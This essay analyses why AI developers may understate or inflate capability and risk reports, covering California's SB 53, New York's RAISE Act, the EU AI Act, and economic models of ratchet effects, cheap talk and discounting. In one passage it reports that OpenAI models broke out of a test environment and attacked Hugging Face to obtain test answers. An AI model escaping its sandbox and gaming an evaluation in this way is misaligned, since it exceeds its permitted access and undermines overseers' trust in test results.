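# Ratchet effects and truthful capability reporting by AI developers

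## What AI developers report, to whom, and why accuracy is in doubt

The ratchet effect is the tendency to hold back performance or information because good results now will lead someone to set harder demands later. The name comes from the mechanical ratchet, which lets a wheel turn only one way. Economists used it to describe factory managers in planned economies, who learned to produce a little less than they could because a record year brought a higher target for the next. The same problem can arise wherever the people who set demands depend on information from the people who must meet them, as in AI regulation. The companies that build the most capable models also test them and write most of the reports that governments read, and governments have not yet settled how much to demand.

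Political economists also use "ratchet effect" to describe public spending that rises in a war or a crisis and does not fall back afterwards, a pattern that Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman described in British budgets in 1961. Unlike that pattern, the ratchet effect in regulation depends on one side knowing something that the other does not.

Suppose a developer is two weeks from releasing a model when its biology tests give mixed results. The model solves laboratory problems better than the company's own experts but fails to plan a full experiment, and the testers disagree about whether another month of work would enable it to do so. The company's safety policy sets a capability threshold, a level of measured ability at which extra safeguards apply. The model crosses this threshold if it can meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon, in which case the company must add filters, tighten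 its security and perhaps postpone the release. Nobody outside the company has seen the results, and the company must decide whether to report that the model crossed the threshold, that it did not, or that the tests are inconclusive.

A developer knows things about its models that the regulator does not, which economists call private information. This includes test scores, how hard the testers tried, which tests the developer dropped, and what its next model, still in training, can already do.

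If finding that a model has crossed a threshold brings heavier duties, for that model and perhaps for later ones, the developer has a reason to report less than it found. This is the ratchet effect. Inflation is the opposite problem of reporting more capability, risk or safety than the reporter believes exists. It tends to go with discounting, in which readers mark down a report to allow for expected bias. If readers take a fifth off every safety figure that companies publish, an honest company whose safeguards block 80% of attacks gets credit for only 64%. It would have to claim 100% to get credit for 80%, and that false claim would confirm the bias readers expected.

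A reporting rule is incentive-compatible when a company does at least as well by reporting truthfully as it would by making any false report. How close current rules come to this depends on what they require companies to report and what happens to a company that reports candidly.

### The reports and the rules behind them

A developer publishes a system card with a new model, describing how it tested the model and what it found. A risk report makes a broader case about whether a company's models, including those that only its staff use, could cause a catastrophe. Developers file incident reports to tell an authority that something has gone wrong. Pre-release access allows outsiders to run their own tests before a model goes on sale, though they see only what the developer lets them see.

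Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, proposed that developers share more information. Developers would tell governments about current and upcoming training runs, and would share risk assessments, near misses and evidence of dangerous capabilities with outside experts and with other developers that did the same. Officials who learned of a new biological or cyber capability could then propose further tests or governance measures. Allowing officials to respond this way is much of the purpose of reporting, but a company might hesitate to report for the same reason.

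California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), took effect in January 2026. It covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it puts the heavier duties on companies with yearly revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which is roughly a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, by helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing cyberattacks or serious crimes unsupervised, or escaping control. With each new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic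 risk from internal use. They must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

In the biology case, the company, not the state, sets the threshold, and SB 53 then requires the company to follow what it wrote. A company that foresees this has a reason to set the threshold high or leave it vague. It can also change the framework later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) points out that nothing sets a substantive standard that a model must meet before release.

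New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has closely tracked California's law since the governor signed amendments in March 2026, but it takes effect only on January 1, 2027. The state opened registration for large developers on November 10, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), and the attorney general announced an enforcement unit a week later, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The bill text from the New York State Senate gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and requires a company to get the state's agreement before sending its internal-use summaries less often. The law firm summary DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) stresses that New York's regulator,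 unlike California's, has broad power to write further rules, and warns that both laws could face a federal challenge. Illinois has a similar statute, SB 315, that takes effect in 2027.

The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold. It presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries "systemic risk", and its provider must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A provider may argue that its model poses no such risk despite exceeding the threshold, which gives it a reason to present the model as less capable than it is. Companies that sign the voluntary Code of Practice also send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model before putting it on the market. These duties have applied since August 2025. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover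 or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The US federal government has officially relied on cooperation. According to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and the order disclaimed any licensing requirement. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outside evaluators are also in a weak position. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) describes how companies grant them access at their own discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement, one release at a time. The paper is about a plan for an industry-funded standards body, and the White House was reportedly reviewing that plan in July.

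The state duties to report incidents are narrower than they sound. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a closed test environment during an internal hacking evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers to the test. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) compares the episode with the definition of a critical safety incident that California, New York and Illinois share. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm such as injury or death. The fourth requires that a model deceive its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the breach met all these conditions. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho,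 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, has called the gap a mistake. Arnold and Llerena add that as long as disclosure stays mostly voluntary, companies that volunteer information will face more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. This disincentive to disclose resembles a small-scale ratchet effect.

More importantly, both states expect to revise their rules based on what they learn. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions that decide who falls under SB 53. From 2028, New York's regulator must publish a yearly report with any amendments it recommends. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 as a way of generating evidence to inform future policy. The revised rules will probably be stricter. In September, California's governor ordered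 state agencies to draw up recommendations on mandatory outside verification and wider incident reporting, and the state's attorney general has since backed a bill to slow AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026).

A developer can reasonably expect, then, that evidence of danger will bring tighter rules, and neither statute guarantees protection from them to the company that supplied the evidence. Both states do limit the company's exposure by exempting incident reports and internal-use summaries from public-records requests and publishing incident data only in anonymous, aggregated form. New rules would also apply to a candid company's rivals, which limits any competitive disadvantage. But with so few companies at the frontier, anonymity offers little protection, and officials can still share incident reports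 with other parts of government.

The penalties for a false report are small compared with what a candid one could cost the company. Let D be that cost, p the chance that a false report is detected, and F the penalty. Considering money alone, candour is at least as good for the company as falsehood when p × F ≥ D. SB 53 caps F at $1 million per violation, less than a day's revenue for the smallest company that bears the full duties. If the chance of detection is one in four, the maximum fine is enough to deter a false report only where candour costs $250,000 or less. New York's maximum of $3 million for repeat violations raises that figure to $750,000, and the EU's maximum, which is never below €15 million, raises it to at least €3.75 million. A few weeks' delay to a leading model could easily cost more. This calculation leaves out a good deal. Penalties for multiple violations can add up,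 customers may leave a company caught lying to the state, and employees may refuse to take part or may report the falsehood themselves.

### One developer, several readers

AI developers report to other audiences besides regulators. The entries in the table are inferences from what each audience can give a developer or take away, and a given incentive may be weaker or absent for a particular company.

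| Audience | What it controls | Pull on reports of capability | Pull on reports of risk | Pull on reports of safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Duties, fines, sometimes release | Down, since more capable models attract heavier duties | Down; up if the company expects strict rules to hurt rivals more | Up, to show that new duties are unnecessary |
| Investors | Capital | Up | Down, since risk suggests liability and delay | Up, unless safeguards look costly |
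| Customers | Revenue | Up | Down | Up on security; down on limits that block legitimate work |
| Rivals | Competing products, talent | Up to claim a lead; down to hide a breakthrough | Up if a warning might slow them; down if they could use it in their own sales | Up on results; down on technical detail |
| Public | Reputation, political pressure | Up while people are impressed; down once they are alarmed | Down; up if candour earns trust | Up |

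A developer can therefore describe the same model in two different ways. If a model is very good at finding flaws in software, the sales team might tell a bank that it works like an expert security researcher, while the policy team tells the state that tests show no material increase in catastrophic risk. Both statements may be defensible, since the sales team can cite the model's best runs and the policy team its average ones, but anyone who read only one of them would misjudge the model.

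Publication makes it somewhat harder for a company to tell different audiences different things, because all of them can read the same system card and regulators can also read the company's advertising. Confidential reporting weakens this check, because customers and investors cannot compare the quarterly summary sent to the Office of Emergency Services with what the company told them. But it also makes candour easier, since a company can admit a problem to the state without alarming the market. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether the officials who receive the summary can test its claims.

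### Four ways a report can be wrong

In the biology example, the developer might report that its model did not cross the threshold when it did. It might make that claim knowing it is false. Or it might describe the failed planning test at length and leave out the laboratory problems that the model solved, which can mislead readers even if every sentence in the report is true.

Weak testing is harder to identify. Getting a model to perform at its best, which specialists call capability elicitation, takes work. They try different instructions, give the model tools, train it further on the task and run it many times. A team that stops after an afternoon can sincerely report that it found little. Finally, a team may do all of that work and still miss an ability that a user discovers a month after release. Honest errors like this will be fairly common because these systems surprise even their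 developers.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which covers false reports and probably some selective ones. Both laws let a company redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security. The company must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could examine it. Both laws also exempt statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances, which protects honest mistakes.

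The same exemption may protect companies whose testing is weak. Neither law specifies how thoroughly a company must assess risk, although New York's regulator might use its rule-making power to do so. Arnold and Llerena argue that if a duty to report begins only with a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum for the assessment, companies have a perverse incentive to assess less rigorously or not at all. SB 53 reduces this incentive a little by requiring large developers to follow their own published frameworks, which must describe how they assess risk, but a company can still promise little in its framework.

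Any of the four faults can lead to the same sentence in a system card, so an outside reader may be unable to tell which one is behind it. Nguyen and colleagues argue that there is no settled science of assessing frontier models: models reach top scores on the standard tests, results come without a stated margin of uncertainty, and a model may change after someone has certified it. An investigator can prove a lie with an internal memo, but showing that a company tested too little requires an agreed measure of how much testing is enough. Disputes over real AI reports have often been about that measure. Assessors who work inside a company could see how the testing was done, but no state law yet requires them. A heavy fine may deter deliberately false reports, but the same fine for an honest error would give companies a reason to test less, because a company that never ran a test has no result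 to misreport.

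## Models of the ratchet effect: when good results bring harder targets

When a good result leads to harder targets, a firm can later lose much of what it earned from that result. The size of the loss depends on how quickly targets respond to results and how much the firm cares about the future. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, modeled this for an enterprise in a planned economy where the planner revises targets by a known rule.

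Suppose a factory earns a bonus b for each unit it produces above target, and the planner adds a share L of any excess to the next year's target. One year the factory produces a single unit more than usual, then goes back to its usual output. It earns an extra b that year. The next year's target is higher by L, which costs the factory bL in lost bonus. But the factory now beats its target by L less than it otherwise would, so the planner's next revision is smaller by L × L, and the target two years on is higher by only L − L², or L(1 − L). The year after that it is higher by L(1 − L)², and so on. At an interest rate of r, these losses together are worth

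bL/(1 + r) + bL(1 − L)/(1 + r)² + bL(1 − L)²/(1 + r)³ + … = bL/(r + L)

in the year of the extra unit. Subtracting this from b leaves the factory with b × r/(r + L).

With an interest rate of 10% and L at 0.4, the factory's net gain is one fifth of the bonus. If the bonus is $100, the factory loses $40, $24 and $14.40 over the next three years, and all its future losses together are worth $80 today. Without interest, the losses would add up to exactly $100 whatever the value of L. The bonus therefore works like an interest-free loan, and the factory gains only from having the money early. A manager who expects to change jobs after one more year loses only $36 in today's money, and so has much less reason to hold back.

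A planner could make up for all this by offering five times the bonus, but only if the factory knows the rule for revising targets and trusts the planner to follow it.

### A planner who cannot make a binding promise

Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole pointed out in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (1983; journal version 1985) that planners seldom commit themselves in this way. Their model has two periods and a firm whose type is either able or weak. The type never changes, and the planner starts out knowing only the odds of each. In each period the planner offers a fixed sum plus a bonus per unit of output, and the firm decides how much to produce. The planner makes no promise about the second period during the first.

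Paying the firm has a social cost, for instance because the money comes from taxes that distort the economy, so the planner wants to leave the firm as little profit as possible. If the planner knew the firm's type, it would offer terms on which the firm just breaks even. Without that knowledge, it must offer terms generous enough to keep a weak firm in business, and an able firm profits from those terms because it produces more cheaply. Economists call this profit an information rent. It grows as the planner becomes more convinced that the firm is weak, so an able firm would like to look weak.

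The weak firm breaks even in the second period whatever it does in the first, so it produces its normal amount. The able firm can produce the amount that suits it best or copy the weak firm. If it produces more, the planner infers that it is able and offers second-period terms that leave it no profit. If it copies the weak firm, it gives up some profit now but keeps its information rent in the second period. It copies the weak firm when the rent, multiplied by a discount factor (how much a dollar next period is worth today), exceeds the profit it gives up.

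The size of the rent depends on what the planner believes about low producers, which depends on how often able firms hide. When an able firm loses little by hiding, it always hides and the planner learns nothing. When it loses a lot, it always reveals itself. In between, Freixas and colleagues found that the able firm must hide some of the time and reveal itself the rest. If able firms never hid, the planner would take every low producer for a weak firm and treat it generously, which would make hiding attractive. As more able firms hide, the planner grows suspicious of low producers and tightens the terms, until an able firm does equally well by hiding or revealing itself.

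A bigger first-period bonus makes hiding more expensive, because the able firm loses more money on every unit it holds back. Freixas and colleagues proved that, as long as hiding gets costlier as the bonus rises, the best first-period bonus is at least as high as the best bonus in a one-period relationship. The planner pays extra early on to find out whether the firm is able or weak. Sometimes the planner does better by setting first-period terms so demanding that a weak firm does not operate. An able firm could then pass for a weak one only by shutting down. This harsher policy can be the best one even when the planner would keep both firms running in a one-period relationship. The ratchet effect also persists under the bonus formula that Weitzman analysed in 1976, which rewards managers for accurate forecasts.

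An AI developer might face a similar choice. Suppose that reporting high capability is worth 3 to it this year, perhaps through new customers, but raises its regulatory burden next year from 2 to 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, the rise of 8 is equivalent to a loss of 7.2 today. This exceeds 3, so the developer hides what its model can do. The regulator could make the report worth more than 7.2 this year, the equivalent of the higher first-period bonus. Or it could promise to keep the rise in burden below 3⅓. A rise of 3, for example, is equivalent to a loss of 2.7 today, so the developer would report.

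The burden of 2 applies if the regulator believes a report of low capability. A regulator that knew about the incentive to hide would probably impose a higher burden on everyone who reported low capability. At a burden of 6⅔, the developer would be indifferent between hiding and reporting truthfully, because hiding would save it only 0.9 × 3⅓, or 3. But a developer whose model really was less capable would then bear a burden of 6⅔ instead of 2, with no way to prove that it deserved the lower one.

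Economists call a binding promise like the cap a commitment. Freixas and colleagues noted that a planner who can commit never does worse, since it could always promise to do what it would have done anyway. They suggested several reasons why planners still do not commit. A planner can change the scheme at will, so firms may not believe the promise, and a successor may not feel bound by it. Long-term plans for many firms are costly to design. The planner may also learn things from other sources, and a full promise would have to specify how it would respond to each.

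### Paying for disclosure

Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, showed why a regulator that offers to pay a firm for revealing its true costs can still fail to learn them. In their model, the regulator buys a project from the same firm in each of two periods. The project's cost equals the firm's inherent cost minus whatever its managers save through effort, and the regulator sees only the resulting cost. Inherent cost can take any value within a range, whereas Freixas and colleagues allowed only two values. The regulator reimburses the project's cost and adds a payment that depends on that cost, but cannot commit in advance to second-period terms. The firm may quit at any time.

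An efficient firm has an incentive to look slightly less efficient than it is. This barely reduces its first-period profit, because a small change from the most profitable choice has little effect on profit. In the second period, the regulator sets easier terms, and the firm's profit rises in proportion to how much it understated its efficiency. The regulator can counter this by paying more to firms that achieve low costs. But a less efficient firm may then strain to reach a low cost once, collect the payment and quit before the harder terms arrive. Gerardi and Maestri (2020), in *Dynamic contracting with limited commitment and the ratchet effect*, call this the "take the money and run" strategy.

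No first-period payment scheme can remove both the temptation to overstate cost and the temptation to understate it. Let G be the change in a firm's first-period payoff, per unit of pretence, when it makes its inherent cost look slightly higher than it is. Each unit of pretence also saves the firm one unit of effort in the second period, which is worth the discount factor δ today. To deter overstatement, G must therefore be −δ or lower. A firm that makes its cost look slightly lower changes its first-period payoff by −G per unit and then quits, so it loses nothing in the second period. To deter understatement, G must be zero or higher. No value of G satisfies both conditions, so no scheme can get every type of firm to reveal itself. The conditions conflict because firms can quit. If a firm that understated its cost had to stay and accept the harder terms, the second condition would become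 G ≥ −δ, and G = −δ would satisfy both.

In the AI example, suppose the regulator offers a grant worth 5 to any developer that reports high capability. A capable developer now gains 8 by reporting, which is more than the 7.2 it loses. But a weaker developer that can fake the report for less than 8 may also file one, take the grant and withdraw its model before the burden of 10 takes effect. This is probably less likely with claims about capability than with a factory's claims about its costs, because a regulator can ask to see the model perform, and it is harder to make a weak model look strong than to make a strong one look weak. Claims about effort, safety or expected costs are harder to check in this way.

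Firms may still be willing to sort themselves into broad groups. Laffont and Tirole showed that this can work when the cost levels the regulator offers are far enough apart. In their main example, the minimum gap grows with the discount factor, so the groups must be coarser when firms care more about the future. When the possible types are all close together, the regulator can do little better than set one cost target for nearly everyone. If the same logic holds for AI, developers would be more willing to report which of a few broad capability bands a model falls in than its exact capability, and a regulator would learn least when the leading developers are nearly equal in capability.

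Longer relationships can make the problem worse. Gerardi and Maestri studied an employer and a worker who may deal with each other indefinitely, where the worker is either productive or unproductive. When both sides are very patient, the employer either never learns which kind of worker it has or drops the unproductive kind at the start. If a productive worker would bring in at most 100 and an unproductive one at most 60, the employer drops unproductive workers only when it thinks the chance of a productive one is above 60%. An AI regulator could similarly set terms that only the strongest developers could bear, which would identify them but drive the rest out of the market.

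### How well the assumptions fit AI

Developers deal with regulators repeatedly, as ratchet models require, through documents for each new AI model and, in California, summaries that are normally quarterly. Frequent review strengthens the ratchet in Weitzman's formula. If the planner revised targets quarterly, with L still at 0.4 and interest at 2.5% a quarter, the factory would keep only about 6% of its bonus. Competition may weaken the ratchet by making developers impatient. A company that thinks this year's competition will decide whether it survives may care little about next year's rules. In the example above, it would report high capability if its discount factor were below 0.375.

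Regulators are also free to tighten their demands. Laffont and Tirole justified their assumption by noting that the current administration cannot bind future ones, and both California and New York have scheduled reviews of their AI laws. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of empirical research, recommends regulation with "explicitly revisable components" because static requirements quickly go out of date. Even if the rules never changed, companies would still have some reasons to understate their capabilities. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) observes that when duties rise with assessed risk, companies gain reasons to minimise their formal exposure, move functions across organisational or national boundaries, and pass risk on to downstream users.

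The assumption that private information lasts is shakier. In the two-period models, the firm's type stays the same, so the regulator can use next year what it learns this year. AI models change much faster than factories, and rivals soon catch up. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) notes that information about AI improvements seems to leak quickly and that other researchers have reproduced breakthroughs from little information. If the regulator could learn nothing about next year's model from this year's secret, a developer would lose little by revealing it. But some facts about a company do carry over from one model to the next, such as how cheaply it can add safeguards or how fast its methods are improving. Laffont and Tirole also found that when a firm's type changes only slightly between periods, full disclosure still costs the regulator more than it is worth.

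Changing conditions can also create times when a worker loses little by being candid. *Progressive Learning* (Acharya and Ortner, 2017) models a worker who knows whether his costs are low or high, and whose work varies in value to the employer over time. A low-cost worker hides his costs because he hopes for high pay in future good times. When business is bad and good times look unlikely, he has less to protect, and the employer can afford to pay him to reveal himself. In the paper's two-period example with a discount factor of 0.6, this is possible in a bad period if the chance that the next period is good is no more than two thirds. By analogy, a developer might be more candid about a model it is about to retire than about the first of a new series.

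A regulator could be harder to hold to its word because there are only a few frontier developers. *Turning the Ratchet* (Ekmekci, Maestri and Wei, 2024) models a principal, such as an employer, that deals with a large number of agents and can break its promises. If it exploits an agent who has revealed low costs, the others see this and stop revealing anything. It therefore keeps its promises as long as it expects to learn enough from the rest, and all the low-cost agents eventually come forward, a few at a time. Each earns a profit for several periods before the principal starts to make full use of what it knows.

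The arrangement fails when the group of patient agents is fixed and finite. Once the last agent has come forward, the principal has nothing more to learn and exploits everyone. The last agent foresees this and stays silent, which removes the principal's reason to treat the one before it well, and so on back to the first. Ekmekci and colleagues add that a steady supply of new information can sustain the arrangement, for example when new agents replace old ones. AI probably resembles this second case more closely, since a regulator that betrays a developer over one model will still want to know about the next. But the agents also have to see when the principal breaks a promise. Confidential reporting makes this harder, because a developer may never find out how the state treated a rival that confided in it.

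A developer's rivals also limit what it can hide. If one company publishes evidence that its model can plan a biology experiment, the regulator will be slower to believe that a similar model from another company cannot. In the earlier example, this would raise the burden on a low report from 2 towards 6⅔, the point at which the developer no longer gains by hiding. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports an experiment in which competition for workers nearly eliminated the ratchet effect. Regulators do not compete for developers in a comparable way, although developers can sometimes choose where to operate.

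Customers and investors counteract the ratchet more directly by rewarding good results. Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, analysed employees whose good results bring both a tougher standard and a better position in the labour market. Whether such an employee wants to look good or bad depends on which effect is larger. For an AI developer, the market reward is large for coding or scientific ability and small or negative for evidence that a model could help someone build a weapon. The ratchet effect should therefore be weak for abilities that sell and stronger for dangerous abilities and flaws in safeguards. Some abilities, such as finding software flaws, are both marketable and dangerous because banks and criminals can both use them.

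### What it costs to promise restraint

In Laffont and Tirole's model, a regulator that can commit in advance does best by offering the same terms in both periods, ignoring what it learned in the first. This solves the ratchet problem in a model of project costs, but an AI regulator may learn that an AI system endangers people outside the bargain, and a promise to do nothing about that would be hard to defend. The same tension appears in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report. Participants warned that without legal protection companies may have strong reasons to suppress information, and they favoured such protection particularly where the aim is to reveal risks early enough for action.

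Kaarbøe and Olsen describe a similar trade-off in promotions. An employer that commits to promote only on verifiable results stops employees from wasting effort on looking talented in other ways, but it may promote the wrong person. Whether the promise is worthwhile depends on how damaging that mistake would be.

In the AI example, a regulator that caps the rise at 3 imposes a burden of 5 on a developer it knows to be highly capable, and appears to give up the other 5 it could impose. Without the cap, however, the developer would have hidden its capability and carried a burden of only 2, so the promised cap increases protection. This argument weakens if the regulator might discover the truth another way, such as through a leak or an outside test. Leaving aside penalties for false reports, a 37.5% chance of discovery raises the expected burden without a cap to 5, and at any higher chance the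 cap reduces protection. Above about 58%, the developer would report even without a cap, because hiding would save it less than 3 on average.

A partial promise may be enough to get firms to reveal their types. Laffont and Tirole cite work by David Baron and David Besanko in which firms can do so in the first period when the regulator promises only to treat them fairly in the second. Some evidence suggests that companies do something similar with their own staff. In surveys of managers from 2011 to 2019, *The Ratchet Effect* found that good results led to higher targets, but not ones that were harder to meet, especially where long-term commitments were more credible.

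A regulator could also keep the cap but reserve the right to exceed it in an emergency, though the exception would have to be narrow. If the developer thinks there is a chance x that the regulator will impose the full burden of 10, it expects its burden to rise by 3 + 5x, and it reports only if x is below about 7%. Lowering the cap to 2 would raise that limit to about 22%, but the regulator would then have to accept a lighter burden on a highly capable developer in every ordinary year.

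## Models of inflated reports and readers who discount them

Suppose a budget officer cuts every request by 20% because departments usually ask for more than they need. A department that needs $100,000 asks for $125,000 and gets the right amount, while another with the same needs asks honestly for $100,000 and gets $80,000. The next year the second department pads its request too, which gives the officer another reason to keep cutting. In this pattern of mutual inflation and discounting, each side's habit is a sensible response to the other's, and neither side can safely stop alone. An officer who stopped cutting would overpay every department that still padded its requests.

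If all departments pad by the same 25%, the officer approves the right sums and loses no information. If they pad by different amounts, the officer, who sees only the requests, cannot tell greater need from greater padding. A third department with the same needs might ask for $150,000 and get $120,000.

In the ratchet models, a firm hides its ability because of how the regulator will later use the information. But inflation can arise in a single report, with no later period. Its severity depends mostly on how much a false claim harms the reporter and how well readers understand the reporter's motives.

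### Claims that cost nothing

Economists call a claim cheap talk when the speaker gives up nothing by making it and nobody can check it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that cheap talk can still convey information, but only in broad categories. In their model, a sender knows a number and a receiver acts on what the sender claims it is. If the sender wants the receiver to act as though the number were slightly higher, the receiver can't trust an exact figure, because the sender would always add a little. A broad category can still be credible, because the sender could exaggerate only by claiming the next one up, which may lead the receiver to act on a higher number than the sender wants.

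Suppose a developer's capability lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the developer wants a customer to treat its model as 0.1 more capable than it is. The developer's claims can then credibly distinguish at most two categories, "low" for anything below 0.3 and "high" for anything above. The customer acts on the midpoint of the claimed category, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". A developer at exactly 0.3 would like the customer to act on 0.4, which is equally far from both midpoints, so it is indifferent between the two claims. Developers below 0.3 prefer to say "low", and those above prefer to say "high".

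If the developer wanted only 0.02 of extra credit, up to five categories would work. With five, the lowest would be 0.04 wide and the highest 0.36 wide, because readers have more reason to doubt claims that flatter the developer. A developer that wants to look less capable to a regulator would reverse the pattern, with a wide category at the bottom and narrow ones at the top. The regulator would therefore learn more from an admission of high capability than from a denial.

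Cheap talk conveys nothing once the developer wants 0.25 or more of extra credit, and developers seeking investment probably want far more than that. Cheap-talk models also have difficulty explaining why reports sound inflated, as Kartik (2008) points out in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*. If misreporting carries no penalty, words have no fixed meaning, so when every company calls its model "revolutionary", readers learn to interpret the word as "new".

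### Claims that cost something

In Kartik's model, claims have a literal meaning and lying hurts the sender, with each further exaggeration hurting more than the last. The harm may come from audits that sometimes catch a lie, the work of falsifying evidence, or a dislike of lying. Nearly every sender still claims more than the truth. Readers expect this and discount the claims, so a sender who told the truth would get less credit than it deserved.

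In one example, a developer wants readers to rate it a full point above its true capability, again on a scale from 0 to 1. It loses the square of any shortfall from that ideal, plus ten times the square of its exaggeration. By Kartik's formulas, a developer at 0.5 claims about 0.6, and readers subtract 0.1. Readers can correct for exaggeration this way up to a true capability of about 0.84. Above that, the scale leaves too little room to exaggerate, and developers all claim the maximum of 1, so readers cannot tell them apart and treat them all as 0.92. If the penalty for exaggeration were a tenth as large, every developer above about 0.09 would claim the maximum, and the reports would reveal very little.

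If there is a highest possible claim, no penalty for lying, however large, removes this bunching at the top. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007) found that without such a ceiling, senders can inflate their claims enough for readers to work out the exact truth, even when the penalty is small. AI reports often have a ceiling, since nobody can score above 100% on a test. If readers take a fifth off every safety figure, a company whose safeguards block 90% of attacks would have to claim 112.5% for readers to arrive at 90%.

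### Readers who do not know the developer's motives

The models so far assume that readers know exactly how much the developer wants to impress them. Paul Fischer and Robert Verrecchia dropped that assumption in a 2000 model of managers who report company earnings, which Trung Nguyen describes in *Reporting Bias* (2015). The same model can describe an AI developer.

A developer with true capability t reports m. It gains k for each unit of capability that readers credit it with, and distorting the report costs it (c/2)(m − t)². Readers put a weight w on the report, so each extra unit claimed raises their estimate by w. One more unit of exaggeration therefore earns the developer kw and costs it c(m − t). The developer exaggerates until the two are equal, which gives

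m = t + wk/c.

If readers know k and c, they can subtract the exaggeration and learn t exactly, so w is 1. With k at 2 and c at 4, the developer adds half a unit to its report, which lowers its payoff by 0.5 and misleads nobody. Reporting honestly would leave it worse off. It would avoid the 0.5 loss, but readers would still subtract half a unit, which would lower its payoff by 1.

When readers do not know k, they cannot work out how much to subtract. Bertomeu, Cheynel and colleagues give the same reason why uncertainty about managers' incentives adds noise to financial reports. The best weight then depends on how much reports vary because of real capability and how much because of motives. If the two are unrelated,

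w = var(t) / (var(t) + w² var(k/c)),

where var is the variance, a measure of spread. With both variances equal to 1, this becomes w(1 + w²) = 1, and w is about 0.68. In this model w is also the share of readers' original uncertainty, measured as variance, that the report removes. About a third of it remains.

Suppose capability is measured relative to the industry average and the average k is zero. One developer is 0.68 above average, has nothing to gain from exaggerating and reports 0.68. Another is exactly average, but its k/c is 1, so it also reports 0.68. Readers credit both with 0.47, which underrates the honest developer by 0.22 and overrates the other by 0.47.

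The value of k can also be negative, meaning that the developer understates its capabilities. For example, a sales agent whose demand forecast helps set their own quota has a reason to forecast low, although the same agent might forecast high when asking for an advertising budget. An AI developer's k is usually positive when it reports to investors, who pay more for a capable company, but the ratchet effect often makes k negative when it reports to a regulator.

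A published system card reaches both audiences, so the developer's incentive depends on the net effect, k. Suppose each unit of believed capability brings the developer a benefit of 3 from investors and a burden of 2 from expected duties. Then k is 1, and the developer exaggerates. Once it has closed its funding round, the benefit from investors may drop to 1, so k falls to −1 and the developer understates. Readers who do not know how the fundraising is going cannot tell whether to adjust the reported capability down or up. Public disputes over AI hype are partly disagreements about whether k is positive or negative.

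A regulator could therefore make reports more informative by requiring developers to disclose their motives, without testing any models itself. If a company had to reveal that executives' pay depended on test scores, readers could correct for that incentive.

Developers might not welcome a rule that made exaggeration impossible. In Fischer and Verrecchia's model, a manager who does not yet know k, the strength of their incentive to raise the share price, gains on average from the freedom to distort if the variance of k exceeds the square of its mean. The rule would therefore help a developer with obvious motives, which wastes resources on exaggeration that readers see through, but would hurt a developer whose motives are hard to guess.

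### Whether inflation and discounting spiral

In this model, developers exaggerate less when readers discount reports more heavily, because they gain less from each unit of exaggeration. Suppose readers start by taking every report at face value, with w at 1. Exaggeration then varies so much that the best weight for the next year is 0.5. At that weight, developers exaggerate half as much and their reports become more reliable, so readers raise the weight to 0.8. The next two weights are 0.61 and 0.73, and later weights converge on 0.68.

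In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) proved that if the tendency to exaggerate is unrelated to true quality or rises with it, there is only one equilibrium in which readers give reports positive weight. If the weakest developers exaggerate most, there can be several such equilibria, and two similar industries could settle at different levels of trust.

Readers can do better than the resting point if they commit to a lower weight. In the example with equal variances, Frankel and Kartik found that the best weight to commit to is about 0.59, which reduces exaggeration enough to lower the average squared error from 0.32 to 0.29. This commitment is hard to keep, because once the reports arrive the reader would rather use a weight of 0.74. Investors are unlikely to keep it, since any investor who ignored useful data would lose out to the others. A regulator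 might, because it has no such competitors. In the ratchet models, a regulator commits to restraint so that firms will reveal their private information. In this model, even a regulator that cares only about accuracy has a reason to commit to not making full use of the reports.

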